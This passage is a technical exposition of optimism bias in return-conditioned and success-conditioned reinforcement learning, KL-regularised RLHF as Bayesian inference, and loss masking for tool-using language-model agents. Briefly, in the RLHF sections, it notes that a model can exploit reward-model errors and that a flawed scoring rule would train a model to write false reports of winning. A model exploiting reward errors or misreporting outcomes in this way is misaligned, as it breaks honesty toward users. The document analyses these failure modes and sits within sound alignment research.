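| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are the best scores each method reached, averaged over three runs. On Connect Four, the paper's text contradicts its table, putting the return-conditioned agent at no more than 0.2, or a 60% win rate. ESPER is ahead with either figure, but whether Decision Transformer beats CQL depends on which is correct. CQL's perfect score on the gambling task shows that estimating average returns is enough to avoid the bias there.

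ESPER also did roughly what the user asked. By changing the request, Paster and colleagues could vary its win rate in 2048 from 30% to 80%. Among versions trained with different settings on the gambling task, those whose clusters leaked information about the next state performed worse, as the theorem predicts. The method needs a decent learned model of the environment, and its training signals work against each other, which can make the results sensitive to the settings.

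Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards and can blend two very different behaviours if their average returns are equal. Their method replaces the return with a learned label z that describes the rest of the trajectory. They require that, given the history and the current action, z has zero mutual information with the next reward and with the next state. The label can therefore reveal what the agent will do but not how the environment will respond.

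They prove that under this constraint the learned policy achieves the average return the method predicts for it, assuming that the recorded data reflect the real environment and that training is exact. When the mutual information is zero, the rewards and transitions among trajectories with label z have their true probabilities, so the policy that imitates those trajectories reproduces their whole distribution, including the average return. In the terms of the variational solution, each label corresponds to a distribution with the true dynamics and its own policy.

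To act, the method draws many labels, predicts the average return for each and uses the label with the highest prediction. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a 1% chance of a return of 100 and a guaranteed return of 10. Conditioning on a return of 100 selects the gamble, which has an average return of 1. If labels can encode only the agent's action, their predicted returns are 1 for the gamble and 10 for the guaranteed option, so the method chooses the guaranteed option.

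In their experiments, the new method's advantage over Decision Transformer grew as the quality of the recorded data fell. On FrozenLake, a grid where the agent may slip sideways, the methods performed similarly when 30% of the recorded actions were random. At 70%, Decision Transformer was little better than imitation, while the new method still learned reasonable policies. It also did better on simulated robot tasks with added noise, especially the harder ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't solve stitching.

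### When the outcome is only pass or fail

In the examples where conditioning preferred the worse action, the payoffs were graded, so one lucky outcome could outrank a good, reliable one. The bias behaves differently when an episode can only succeed, for a reward of 1, or fail, for a reward of 0. Suppose that action A succeeds 90% of the time and action B 50%, with β = 0.1 and a uniform prior. Exact conditioning gives them the weights

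A: 0.9 × e¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 19,824

B: 0.5 × e¹⁰ + 0.5 ≈ 11,014

and so picks A with probability 0.64. The fixed-dynamics solution uses the average rewards, with weights e⁹ and e⁵, and picks A with probability 0.98. The success rate is 0.70 under the prior, 0.76 under the action posterior and 0.89 under the fixed-dynamics solution.

Exact conditioning is still optimistic here. Its log-mean-exp values are 0.99 for A and 0.93 for B, so the two actions look almost equally good. But it ranks them correctly for every β, because an action with success rate p has weight 1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1), which rises with p. Lowering β, however, does little to raise the probability of A under exact conditioning. As β approaches zero, that probability approaches only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.643, compared with 1 under the fixed-dynamics solution.

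That limit is plain success conditioning, which imitates the successful episodes and discards the rest. Russo, whose proof that it never lowers the success rate came up earlier, also works out which optimisation problem it solves. Let u(a) be the success rate after action a in some state and ū its average under the old policy π₀. Success conditioning changes the policy to

π₊(a) = π₀(a) u(a)/ū

If the agent uses π₊ for this one choice and π₀ afterwards, its success rate becomes

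Σₐ π₊(a) u(a) = ū + Var(u)/ū

where the variance is over the actions that π₀ takes. The relative improvement is therefore Var(u)/ū², which Russo calls the action-influence. It measures how much the random choice of action affects the outcome. For A and B it is 0.04/0.49 ≈ 0.08, which takes the success rate from 0.70 to 0.76. If the agent uses π₊ at every step, the relative improvement from each state is at least this large.

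Var(u)/ū² also measures how far the policy moved from π₀. The chi-squared divergence of π₊ from π₀ is the average under π₀ of (π₊(a)/π₀(a) − 1)², and substituting the formula for π₊ gives Var(u)/ū². So in every state, the relative improvement from one changed choice, the size of the policy change as measured by this divergence, and the action-influence are equal.

A trust-region method looks for the policy with the largest estimated improvement within a fixed distance of the old policy, where the estimate assumes that the agent visits the same states as before. According to Russo's main theorem, success conditioning exactly solves this problem when the distance is the chi-squared divergence, averaged over the states that successful episodes visit, and the limit on that distance is the average action-influence over the same states. The data determine this limit, whereas the user chooses it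 in widely used trust-region methods such as TRPO.

The chi-squared divergence heavily penalises putting more probability on rare actions. If the old policy takes an action once in 10,000 tries, a policy at a chi-squared distance of 1 can take it at most about 1% of the time, compared with about 16% under a limit of 1 on KL(π‖π₀). The formula for π₊ limits such increases because no success rate exceeds 1, so no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/ū. If half the old policy's episodes succeed, an action's probability can at most double.

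### Timidity instead of recklessness

Success conditioning can therefore fail by changing the policy too little. In Russo's example, two arms succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the old policy picks them equally often. The new policy picks the better arm with probability 0.505, so the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the way to the 0.505 that always picking the better arm would achieve.

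Repeating the procedure with fresh data from each new policy would help, but slowly. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 0.505/0.495, so the policy would need about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time. For A and B, four rounds would raise the probability of choosing A to 0.91. Russo notes that progress could also stall if the policy stops trying some actions.

This account also changes how to read another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, which they use to show that the bias can persist whatever return the user requests. One arm succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the record, and the other succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the rest. Conditioning on success gives each arm a probability of one half, because the worse arm was tried so often that its lucky successes match the better arm's in number. The resulting policy is far from always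 choosing the better arm, but it succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 18% for the policy that collected the record.

Yang and colleagues tested this kind of problem with 1,000 recorded pulls, varying how unbalanced the record was. Return-conditioned learning did not favor one arm over another in any case, while their method came close to the best possible result.

Because the improvement equals the size of the policy change, Russo suggests using the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies as a diagnostic. One can calculate it from the successful episodes already collected, without running the new policy. A value near zero means that the update achieved almost nothing.

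These results describe a policy that has learned the successful episodes' action probabilities exactly. Russo shows that if training leaves an excess prediction loss of Δ, the success rate can differ from the ideal by up to √(MΔ/2). Here M is based on the ratio of how often successful episodes visit a state to how often π₊ visits it, and equals the largest such ratio over all states. M is 1 when the environment is deterministic, as when a language model generates text. If every successful episode passes through a state that can be reached only through a one-in-ten chance event, M is at least 10, because π₊ reaches that state in only a tenth of its episodes. Much of the training data then comes from situations the policy will seldom face.

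### Thresholds and other stand-ins for the reward

Conditioning on success is safe only when the reward depends on success alone, and adding even a small penalty can reverse the correct ranking. Suppose that action A, which succeeds 90% of the time, also incurs a penalty of 0.1. Its average reward of 0.8 is still well above B's 0.5. But at β = 0.1, the penalty divides A's weight by e, which reduces it to about 7,293, while B's stays at 11,014. Exact conditioning now picks A only 40% of the time, while the fixed-dynamics solution picks it 95% of the time. Any penalty above 0.059, the gap between the two log-mean-exp values, reverses the ranking.

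With graded rewards, a common shortcut is to count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold, or to imitate only the top few per cent of episodes. Russo treats this as replacing the true objective with a proxy and gives an exact formula for the effect. In each state,

gain from proxy / gain from faithful conditioning = √(proxy influence / true influence) × correlation

In faithful conditioning, described earlier, each episode succeeds at random with probability equal to its rescaled return. The influences are the action-influences under the two definitions of success, and the correlation measures whether the same actions are better than average under both. A proxy can therefore do better than faithful conditioning if it separates the actions more sharply, but it makes the policy worse if the correlation is negative.

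The choice between the sure 1 and the one-in-ten chance of 5 shows both effects. The policy that collected the data averages 0.30.

| What counts as success | Success rate, safe action | Success rate, gamble | New probability of gambling | New average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: chance proportional to rescaled reward | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Reward of at least 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
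| Reward above 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Exponential weight, β = 1 | 0.018 | 0.102 | 0.85 | −0.19 |

A threshold that the safe action just passes gives 1.5 times the gain of faithful conditioning. With a slightly higher threshold, only winning gambles pass, the correlation changes from +1 to −1, and the policy loses 0.70. The exponential weight from the earlier sections is also a proxy with a correlation of −1.

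Russo's example has 100 arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and a starting policy that chooses among them at random. Ninety-nine arms average 0.5, but most of their rewards are close to 0 or 1. The other arm averages 0.9, and nearly all of its rewards are close to that. Moderately high thresholds improve the average reward substantially more than faithful conditioning does. As the threshold rises further, the gain shrinks and then becomes a loss, because the volatile arms produce extreme rewards more often than the reliable one.

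If all the volatile arms have the same distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is in the middle of Russo's range, a volatile arm becomes more likely than the good arm to exceed the threshold at about 0.97. The good arm, with distribution Beta(18, 2), exceeds 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with 30% for a volatile arm. It exceeds 0.99 about 1.5% of the time, compared with 6.4%. Above 0.97, the loss relative to the starting policy is small, since that policy averages 0.504 and no arm averages less than 0.5. The loss would be larger if the volatile arms were also bad on average, as the gamble is.

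The diagnostic based on policy change doesn't detect this failure because it measures improvement in the proxy. When only rewards above 1 count as success in the gamble, the chi-squared divergence is 1, compared with 0.29 for faithful conditioning. A divergence of 1 correctly indicates that the success rate, as the threshold defines it, doubles from 5% to 10%, but the average reward falls from 0.30 to −0.40.

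## Why the posterior is exact for generated text

Optimism bias arises when the environment changes randomly in ways the agent cannot control. No such changes occur when a language model writes a whole response by itself, so exact conditioning gives a policy the model can carry out.

### Writing as a decision problem

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the response ends. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) casts this as a decision problem in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. The dynamics only append:

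p(s'|s,a) = 1 if s' is s followed by a, and 0 otherwise

If the text is "The capital of France is" and the model writes "Paris", only one next state is possible. Two runs on the same prompt can still give different responses, but this randomness comes from π(a|s), which training can change.

Write x for the prompt and y for the response, with tokens y₁ to y_T. Every transition factor in the trajectory's probability equals 1, which leaves

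π₀(y|x) = ∏ₜ π₀(yₜ | x, y₁,…,yₜ₋₁)

Text generation fits Todorov's models, in which the controller directly chooses the next-state probabilities. Each token leads to its own next state, so choosing token probabilities is the same as choosing next-state probabilities, and the pretrained model serves as the passive dynamics. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the KL-penalised objective for language models from Kappen's and Todorov's work to Ziegler and colleagues, who adopted it for fine-tuning in 2019.

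### The posterior, one token at a time

The reward usually arrives once, for the finished response. For a given prompt, the trajectory posterior is then

p(y|x, O = 1) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the responses π₀ would write to that prompt.

To sample from this distribution, a model needs next-token probabilities. As before, V(s) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the ways π₀ would complete the text s. For a finished response, V is the reward itself. Each token leads to a single next state, so, as with any deterministic dynamics, the log-mean-exp and expected-value backups coincide, and so do the action posterior and the fixed-dynamics solution. Writing sa for the text s with token a appended, the policy is

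π*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp((V(sa) − V(s))/β)

Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, interpret V(sa) − V(s) as β times the change in the log-probability of success from adding the token. Multiplying the factors for a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves π₀(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − V(x))/β), which is the posterior because V(x) = β log Z(x). *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) calls V(x) the soft value of the prompt.

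The posterior is therefore itself a policy, and the gap in the variational bound can reach zero:

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) = V(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The KL divergences here compare distributions over whole responses. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that, without discounting, summing the divergences between next-token distributions along the response gives the same penalty. Discounting would also make the dynamics random again, because it amounts to a chance that the episode ends early.

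Cohen and colleagues use the cancellation in training. They define the value of a partial text as the prompt's value plus β times the sum of log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) over the tokens generated so far. These values satisfy the backward recursion at every step for any model, because the model's next-token probabilities sum to 1. An error can occur only at the last token, where the value should equal the reward, so training has to satisfy one equation per response instead of one per token.

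### The gamble as text

Suppose a prompt asks the model to play the earlier game and write out what happens. The model writes "safe" or "risky", and after "risky" it writes "win" or "lose". The pretrained model writes "risky" half the time and follows it with "win" one time in ten. A fixed scoring rule gives 1 for "safe", 5 for "risky win" and −1 for "risky lose".

The prior probabilities and rewards are the same as in the original gamble, so the posterior at β = 1 is also the same: 0.830 for "risky win", 0.019 for "risky lose" and 0.152 for "safe". No policy could produce these proportions when the environment drew the result, but the model can now produce them by writing "risky" with probability 0.848 and then "win" with probability 0.978. This gives an average reward of 4.28.

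The values illustrate the cancellation. The prompt has a value of 2.19. Writing "risky" raises it to 2.72, and then writing "win" raises it to 5, the reward for that response. Writing "safe" instead of "risky" lowers it from 2.19 to 1.

| β | Average reward when the environment draws the result | Average reward when the model writes the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.40 | 4.99 |
| 1 | −0.19 | 4.28 |
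| 2 | 0.28 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

Both columns use the action posterior. When the model writes the result, lowering β raises the average reward to the maximum of 5.

The high score doesn't mean that anyone has won, because "win" is only a word in the response. If the user wanted a report of a real draw, this scoring rule would reward false reports, and the posterior would produce them 83% of the time. The error would be in the reward, because the inference would still be exact.

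### RLHF as Bayesian inference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method that aims at this posterior. Raters compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which response people prefer. The language model is then trained to score well with the reward model, with a KL penalty to keep it close to a reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty guards against the model exploiting the reward model's errors, which it might do if it maximised the learned reward alone.

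Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, justify the penalty differently. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, so in the example it would always write "risky win". They call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is the posterior above, with the original model as the prior.

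They derive the result with an optimality variable, and one of their examples makes the exponential look less arbitrary. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, then exp(r) is that probability, and the posterior is the original model conditioned on its text being inoffensive.

The argument separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. To rule out curse words, for instance, one can give weight 0 to any text that contains one and weight 1 to the rest, which leaves all clean texts in their original proportions. Rejection sampling can reach such a target without training, by discarding each unacceptable response and drawing another. It also works with graded rewards. In the text version of the gamble, the program would keep each response with probability exp(r − 5) and would need about 17 attempts on average. The kept responses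 would follow the posterior exactly. A gambler in the original game cannot use this method, because the losses still count.

Korbak and colleagues treat each response as a single choice and say that language models have no notion of state. This simplification loses nothing for generated text, because the model receives no outside input while it writes, so choosing a whole response at once and choosing it token by token allow the same distributions. But the simplification also leaves transition factors out of their derivation, so the derivation doesn't by itself cover transcripts partly written by something other than the model.

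They go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without the KL penalty degrades the model, whereas methods that minimise a KL divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work well, so the divergence must explain the success. The first half of this argument depends on wanting varied text, and they concede that in translation or summarisation there is a case for wanting only the best output. The second half is about which description is more illuminating, because one can always include the penalty in the reward and call the result reinforcement learning.

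Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, also applies conditioning to pretraining. The most successful of several objectives he compared was a simple one, in which the model learns to imitate internet text conditioned on a score for how well the text matches human preferences.

### Imitating good responses

Imitating successful episodes led to bad gambles in random environments because it approximates the moment projection. For text, the posterior is itself a policy, so both directions of the KL divergence are zero when the fitted policy equals the posterior. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) compares three ways of fitting the posterior: maximising the penalised reward, weighted imitation, and regression on the logarithm of the probability ratio. All three have the same optimum if the model can represent the posterior, but their optima can differ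 if it can't.

Russo's bound on training error is also tightest here, because its distribution-shift factor M equals 1 for responses to a single prompt. If training leaves an excess prediction loss of 0.02 per response, the success rate is within 0.10 of the ideal. With M = 10, the bound would be 0.32.

Russo also shows that if the trainer collects new responses after every gradient step, the update points in the same direction as an ordinary policy gradient on the success rate. The reference point moves with the model, so nothing holds the model near the original prior, and the procedure no longer targets the posterior that Korbak and colleagues describe.

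### Conditioning on the prompt

The exactness holds for each prompt separately. Someone else writes the prompt, which makes it the initial state, and exact conditioning tilts initial states. If D(x) is the probability of prompt x in the dataset, a joint posterior over prompts and responses is

p(x,y|O = 1) ∝ D(x) Z(x) × π*(y|x)

The second factor is the right policy, but the first favours prompts on which high scores are easy to get.

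Suppose that half the prompts are easy programming tasks, which the original model solves 90% of the time, and half are hard ones, which it solves 10% of the time. As in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, a solution that passes its tests scores 0 and any other scores −1. With β = 0.1, 90% of the prompts in the joint posterior are easy. The model can't change which prompts users send, so even the best policy on the real prompts has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the joint posterior. Someone who measured progress by this divergence would wrongly conclude that the best policy could still improve.

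Differences in scale between prompts have a much larger effect. If a reward model scores every answer about cooking near 2 and every answer about law near 1, the joint posterior at β = 0.1 gives cooking questions about 22,000 times the weight of legal ones. The standard objective avoids this because it draws prompts from a fixed dataset and applies the KL penalty within each prompt. Zhang notes that subtracting from the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the target policy unchanged.

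Selecting the training data can still produce the joint posterior. If a team pools the responses to all its prompts and keeps those with the highest scores, its dataset will consist mostly of cooking answers. Keeping every correct solution to the programming tasks has a similar but milder effect, and M then exceeds 1, even though the text itself involves no luck. Restoring each prompt's original share of the data fixes this, as long as every prompt has at least one good response.

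### Rewards that vary for the same text

Exactness also requires the reward to be a fixed function of the prompt and response. Zhang assumes this, as do Cohen and colleagues. A reward model normally meets this condition because it gives the same text the same score each time, even if the raters who supplied its training data disagreed. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF studies in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

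The condition fails if the reward is a human rating or a judgement sampled from a language model. The judgement is then a random environment transition after the last token. Let R be the random score of a response. Exact conditioning gives the response the weight E[exp(R/β)], whereas the optimum of KL-regularised training gives it exp(E[R]/β).

Suppose a judge always gives response A a score of 0.7, and gives response B either 1 or 0 with equal probability. The original model writes both equally often. With β = 0.1, KL-regularised training uses the average scores, 0.7 and 0.5, and gives a policy that picks B 12% of the time. Exact conditioning picks B 91% of the time, because B's log-mean-exp score is 0.93. This optimism bias comes from randomness in the judge's scores, not in the environment.

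The error grows with the noise in the judge's scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance premium Var(R)/(2β) adds only about 0.05 to a response's value at β = 0.1. Averaging several judgements before taking the exponential also reduces the error. For response B, averaging six judgements lowers the value to 0.69, just below A's 0.70. If the judge can only pass or fail a response, the noise weakens the preference for better responses but does not reverse it, as with the pass-or-fail rewards in the previous section.

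Whether a training method has this bias depends on how it uses the score. Policy gradients multiply by the score, so the noise averages out. Weighted imitation with weights exp(R/β) exponentiates each noisy score before averaging, so it favours responses with erratic scores. The two losses that Cohen and colleagues consider for fitting the final value differ in the same way. A squared loss pulls the value towards the average score, while a cross-entropy loss with target exp(R/β) pulls it towards the log-mean-exp. The tests in their experiments are deterministic, so the two losses have the same optimum.

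*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses exponential weighting deliberately. It analyses a model that must choose among responses with fixed rewards. If the best response has probability p and beats the second best by Δ, then an exponential weight with β no larger than Δ/log(1/p) gives only the best response a positive advantage, so the update raises its probability and lowers all the others. For p = 0.01 and Δ = 0.5, β must be at most about 0.11. Below some value, though, reducing β further makes the best response gain less from each update.

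This kind of risk-seeking is harmless when the rewards are fixed, because the only randomness is in the model's own sampling, and the model can produce a good response again. With a noisy judge, the same weighting would also favour responses that scored well only by chance. The paper's analysis doesn't cover that case.

### The optimum and the trained model

The posterior is the exact optimum of the objective, but training may stop well short of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that practical methods approximate the optimum because there are too many possible responses to list. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, samples responses and adjusts the model step by step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for the posterior to eliminate the reward and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

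The shortfall can be large when successes are rare. If the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and success scores 0 and failure −1, the posterior at β = 0.1 solves it 96% of the time. But a trainer who samples 64 responses will see no correct solution 94% of the time, and then has nothing to reinforce. Cohen and colleagues note that finding one correct response to a hard prompt can take thousands of attempts, which is one reason their method reuses old responses. On competitive programming tasks, their method solved more problems within ten attempts than PPO did.

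The network may also be unable to represent the posterior, as Korbak and colleagues point out. Even when it can, the program that generates text may use different probabilities than training did. Zhang lists numerical rounding and changes to the sampling procedure among the causes. For example, a lower sampling temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, so the responses no longer follow the posterior the model learned.

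One can measure part of the shortfall. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) scores models by average reward minus the KL penalty, the left side of the identity above, because a higher score always means a smaller distance from the optimum. In the text version of the gamble at β = 1, the original model scores 0.30 and a model that always writes "risky win" scores 2.00. The optimum scores 2.19, so their distances from it are 1.89 and 0.19.

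The score can rank models without Z(x), but computing the distance itself requires Z(x), which small samples underestimate. A batch of twenty responses from the original model contains no "risky win" 36% of the time. The optimum estimated from such a batch is 1 or less, so the model that always writes "risky win" would appear to exceed it. Zhang proves that the usual sample estimate of β log Z(x) is never too high on average.

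Korbak and colleagues also mention a pattern that their account doesn't yet explain. In RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The posteriors follow this pattern in the simple case where the rewards of the original model's responses are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is σ, the posterior raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL) for every β. This doesn't establish why the pattern appears in training, because a training run holds β fixed and may not pass through the posteriors for larger values of β.

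## Agents whose transcripts contain tool and user output

A language model that works as an agent writes only part of its transcript. A search agent writes a query and a search engine adds the results, a coding agent writes a command and a terminal prints the output, and a customer-service agent asks a question that a person answers. The model reads these added observation tokens before it continues but doesn't choose them, so they belong to the dynamics. Conditioning on success is therefore exact only for the stretches that the model writes itself.

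### What conditioning does to a tool

Let s be the transcript so far, a everything the model writes in its next turn, and o the observation that follows. A transcript then has the prior probability

p₀(τ) = ∏ₜ π₀(aₜ|sₜ) p(oₜ|sₜ,aₜ)

where s₁ is the prompt and each later sₜ₊₁ is sₜ followed by aₜ and oₜ. The last turn ends the transcript, so no observation follows it. Conditioning on O = 1 tilts the observations as it tilted the next states before, multiplying the probability of each one by a factor proportional to exp(V(sao)/β), where sao is s followed by a and o.

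Suppose that success scores 1, failure scores 0 and β = 0.1. A test suite that fails half the time because of a slow server passes in 99.995% of posterior transcripts. A user who accepts a proposed refund three times in ten accepts it in 99.99% of them. If an agent can answer only when its search returns a certain page, which happens one time in ten, the search returns that page in 99.96% of them.

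In the gamble, the model can match the posterior exactly if it writes the outcome itself, but not if a tool writes "win" or "lose" with the same odds. With the tool, the posterior still gives "risky win" a probability of 0.83, but the model can produce it with probability at most 0.1. The strings alone don't distinguish the two cases, so a trainer needs a record of whether the model or the tool wrote each token.

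Some tools, such as a search engine with a fixed index, should return the same result whenever they receive the same query. For a single known prompt, such a tool is deterministic, and the posterior is again a policy the model could carry out. But a network is trained on thousands of prompts and then used on new ones, for which it can't predict with certainty what the index holds. Search results are therefore still random given the transcript, even though the index determines them.

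### A divergence that counts only the model's tokens

Let π be the model in training and q(τ) the distribution of transcripts it produces with the same tools as the reference model π₀. The observation factors cancel in the ratio q(τ)/p₀(τ), as the transition factors did before:

KL(q‖p₀) = E_q[ Σₜ log(π(aₜ|sₜ)/π₀(aₜ|sₜ)) ] = E_q[ Σₜ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π₀(·|sₜ)) ]

Observations still affect the result, because the average is over transcripts partly produced by tools. But the formula doesn't use the probabilities of those observations.

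*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an objective of this form to train models that alternate between reasoning and searching. It treats the search engine as part of the environment and includes it in both the trained and the reference distribution.

It is easy to compute the wrong quantity by accident. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a transcript, including the ones a tool wrote, and a program that sums log(π/π₀) over the whole transcript will pick those up too. Write π(o|s,a) for the model's prediction of an observation. Each observation then adds, on average,

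E_p[ log(π(o|s,a)/π₀(o|s,a)) ] = KL(p‖π₀) − KL(p‖π)

where p is the tool's true distribution. The extra term is positive if training has made the model better at predicting its tools and negative if it has made the model worse. Neither has anything to do with how the model behaves.

Suppose the reference model predicts a win with the correct probability of 0.1, and the trained model gambles with probability 0.848 and predicts a win with probability 0.978. The true divergence is 0.27. Each gamble adds −3.12 on average to the faulty sum, which brings the estimate to −2.38, although a KL divergence can't be negative. With β = 1, the KL penalty would add 2.38 to the model's reward because the model mispredicts the odds.

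Other programs compare the two models' full next-token distributions at every position and add up the divergences. That sum can't be negative, but at observation positions it ties the model's predictions of tool output to the reference model's, which constrains the network without constraining the agent's actions. Jin and colleagues leave retrieved tokens out of the sum when they train with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of attempts at each prompt and scores each one against the group's average.

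### Reward minus luck

The policy with the highest average reward minus β times this divergence is the fixed-dynamics solution, applied to turns. The formulas for V and for the policy, π*, stay the same, and the expected-value backup averages over observations:

Q(s,a) = E[V(sao)]

The recursion can also run token by token, starting from the end of the transcript, where the value is the reward. The value before each token is a soft maximum over the possible next tokens if the model writes that token, and an average over them if a tool or user does.

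For the gamble with a tool and β = 1, the prompt has a value of 0.53. Writing "risky" lowers it to −0.4. The tool then raises it to 5 one time in ten and lowers it to −1 the other nine times. These jumps of +5.4 and −0.6 average zero, and the model had no part in them. Call the sum of all such jumps in a transcript its luck:

L(τ) = Σₜ (V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ,aₜ))

Adding up the changes in value from the prompt x to the final reward, and using the formula for π*, gives the distribution of transcripts under the best policy:

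q*(τ) = p₀(τ) exp((r(τ) − L(τ) − V(x))/β)

Unlike the trajectory posterior, this weighting subtracts luck, the difference between the actual and expected return, before taking the exponential. A winning gamble counts as 5 − 5.4 = −0.4 and a losing one as −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so both get the same weight and keep their true proportions.

Some methods designed for text-only responses therefore fail when the transcript includes tool output. Cohen and colleagues, for example, rely on the log-ratios of a response's tokens adding up to (r − V(x))/β. With tools, they must add up to (r − L − V(x))/β, where L is the total change in value caused by the observations. Computing L requires a value estimate before and after every observation, which their method is meant to avoid.

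### Loss masking

Loss masking leaves observation tokens out of the training loss. The model still reads them as context, but it isn't trained to make them more or less likely.

The reason is clearest in PPO, which Jin and colleagues use by default. PPO collects transcripts with an older copy of the model. To correct for this, it multiplies the advantage of each token (how much better things went than expected) by the ratio of the new model's probability for that token to the old model's. A tool would have written its output with the same probability for either model, so the right ratio for that output is 1, which doesn't depend on the network's weights and gives no gradient.

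If the trainer leaves observation tokens in the loss, the update treats the tool's text as if the model had chosen it. The update raises the probability the model gives that text if the transcript went well and lowers it if the transcript went badly, even though the tool did return the text. In the gamble, this pushes the predicted chance of a win towards 1. Subtracting an average reward doesn't remove the effect, though it would if the model had sampled the tokens from its own distribution.

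Jin and colleagues measured the effect of masking by training Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with and without the mask, and testing them on seven question-answering datasets. The models answer factual questions and can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each search returns three passages. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the reference answer.

| Model | Average score, masked | Average score, unmasked | Datasets where masking did better |
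|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.343 | 7 of 7 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.303 | 0.262 | 5 of 7 |

The two exceptions are small and occur on datasets where the smaller model rarely answers correctly (0.049 against 0.053, and 0.088 against 0.104). Each setting has a single score, so it's hard to say how much the scores would change if the experiment were repeated. For comparison, switching the larger model from PPO to GRPO lowered its average from 0.431 to 0.350, nearly as much as removing the mask did.

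This is decent evidence that optimising text the model didn't write does harm, but it doesn't test optimism bias, because the index was fixed and the search results involved little luck. Jin and colleagues attribute the gain to more stable training.

*R-Search* (2025) gives a similar reason for its mask, that retrieved documents add noise to the gradient and pull it away from the intended objective. It still trains on the evidence passages that the model writes after reading the documents. This fits the derivation, because masking depends on who wrote a token, not where its content came from. Text that the program writes should therefore be masked even if it reads like the model's. In *Search-R1*, for example, when the model produces neither a valid query nor an answer, the program inserts a first-person sentence admitting the mistake and promising to think again.

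*MaskSearch* (2025) also applies masking outside reinforcement learning, during supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce transcripts that a stronger system wrote.

### A mask doesn't undo the selection

Masking protects an agent from optimism bias only if the rest of the training method averages over chance outcomes. The table gives the optimum of each of four procedures on the gamble with a tool, for β = 1 and a reference model that writes "safe" and "risky" equally often.

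| Procedure | Probability of gambling | What it teaches about the chance of a win | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised policy gradient, observations masked | 0.198 | Nothing | 0.72 |
| Imitation weighted by exp(r/β), observations masked | 0.848 | Nothing | −0.19 |
| Imitation weighted by exp(r/β), observations included | 0.848 | 0.978 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of the top-return episodes only, observations masked | 1 | Nothing | −0.40 |

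The loss for weighted imitation of whole transcripts has two parts:

−E[ w Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] − E[ w Σₜ log π(oₜ|sₜ,aₜ) ], with w = exp(r/β)

Masking deletes the part on the right. The part on the left still multiplies every action by w, and w is large when the tool happened to write "win". So the mask stops the model from learning that gambles usually win, but it still learns to gamble as if they did. (A real network shares weights between the two parts, so in practice they would not be fully separate.)

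The policy gradient avoids this bias, as it does with a noisy judge, because it multiplies by the reward itself. Weighted imitation would also give 0.198 if its weights were exp((r − L)/β), but the trainer would then have to estimate the luck term L.

A cruder remedy, similar to averaging several judgements of one response, is to run the tool several times after the same action and average the rewards. Averaging n independent runs has the same effect on the gamble's value as multiplying β by n at that step only. Two runs reduce the probability of gambling from 0.848 to 0.53, five reduce it to 0.28, and ten to 0.23. For a coding agent, this means saving the state of the sandbox (the isolated computer it works on) and continuing from it several times, which takes a lot of compute when tasks last hours.

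GRPO can also introduce an error in the opposite direction from optimism bias, by undervaluing rare, large rewards. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) gives the advantage of an attempt as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two attempts with different rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however far apart the rewards are. A gamble that wins one time in ten then gets a lower average advantage than the safe action, even if the prize is very large. The error shrinks as the group grows, and pass-or-fail rewards include no very large prizes to undervalue.

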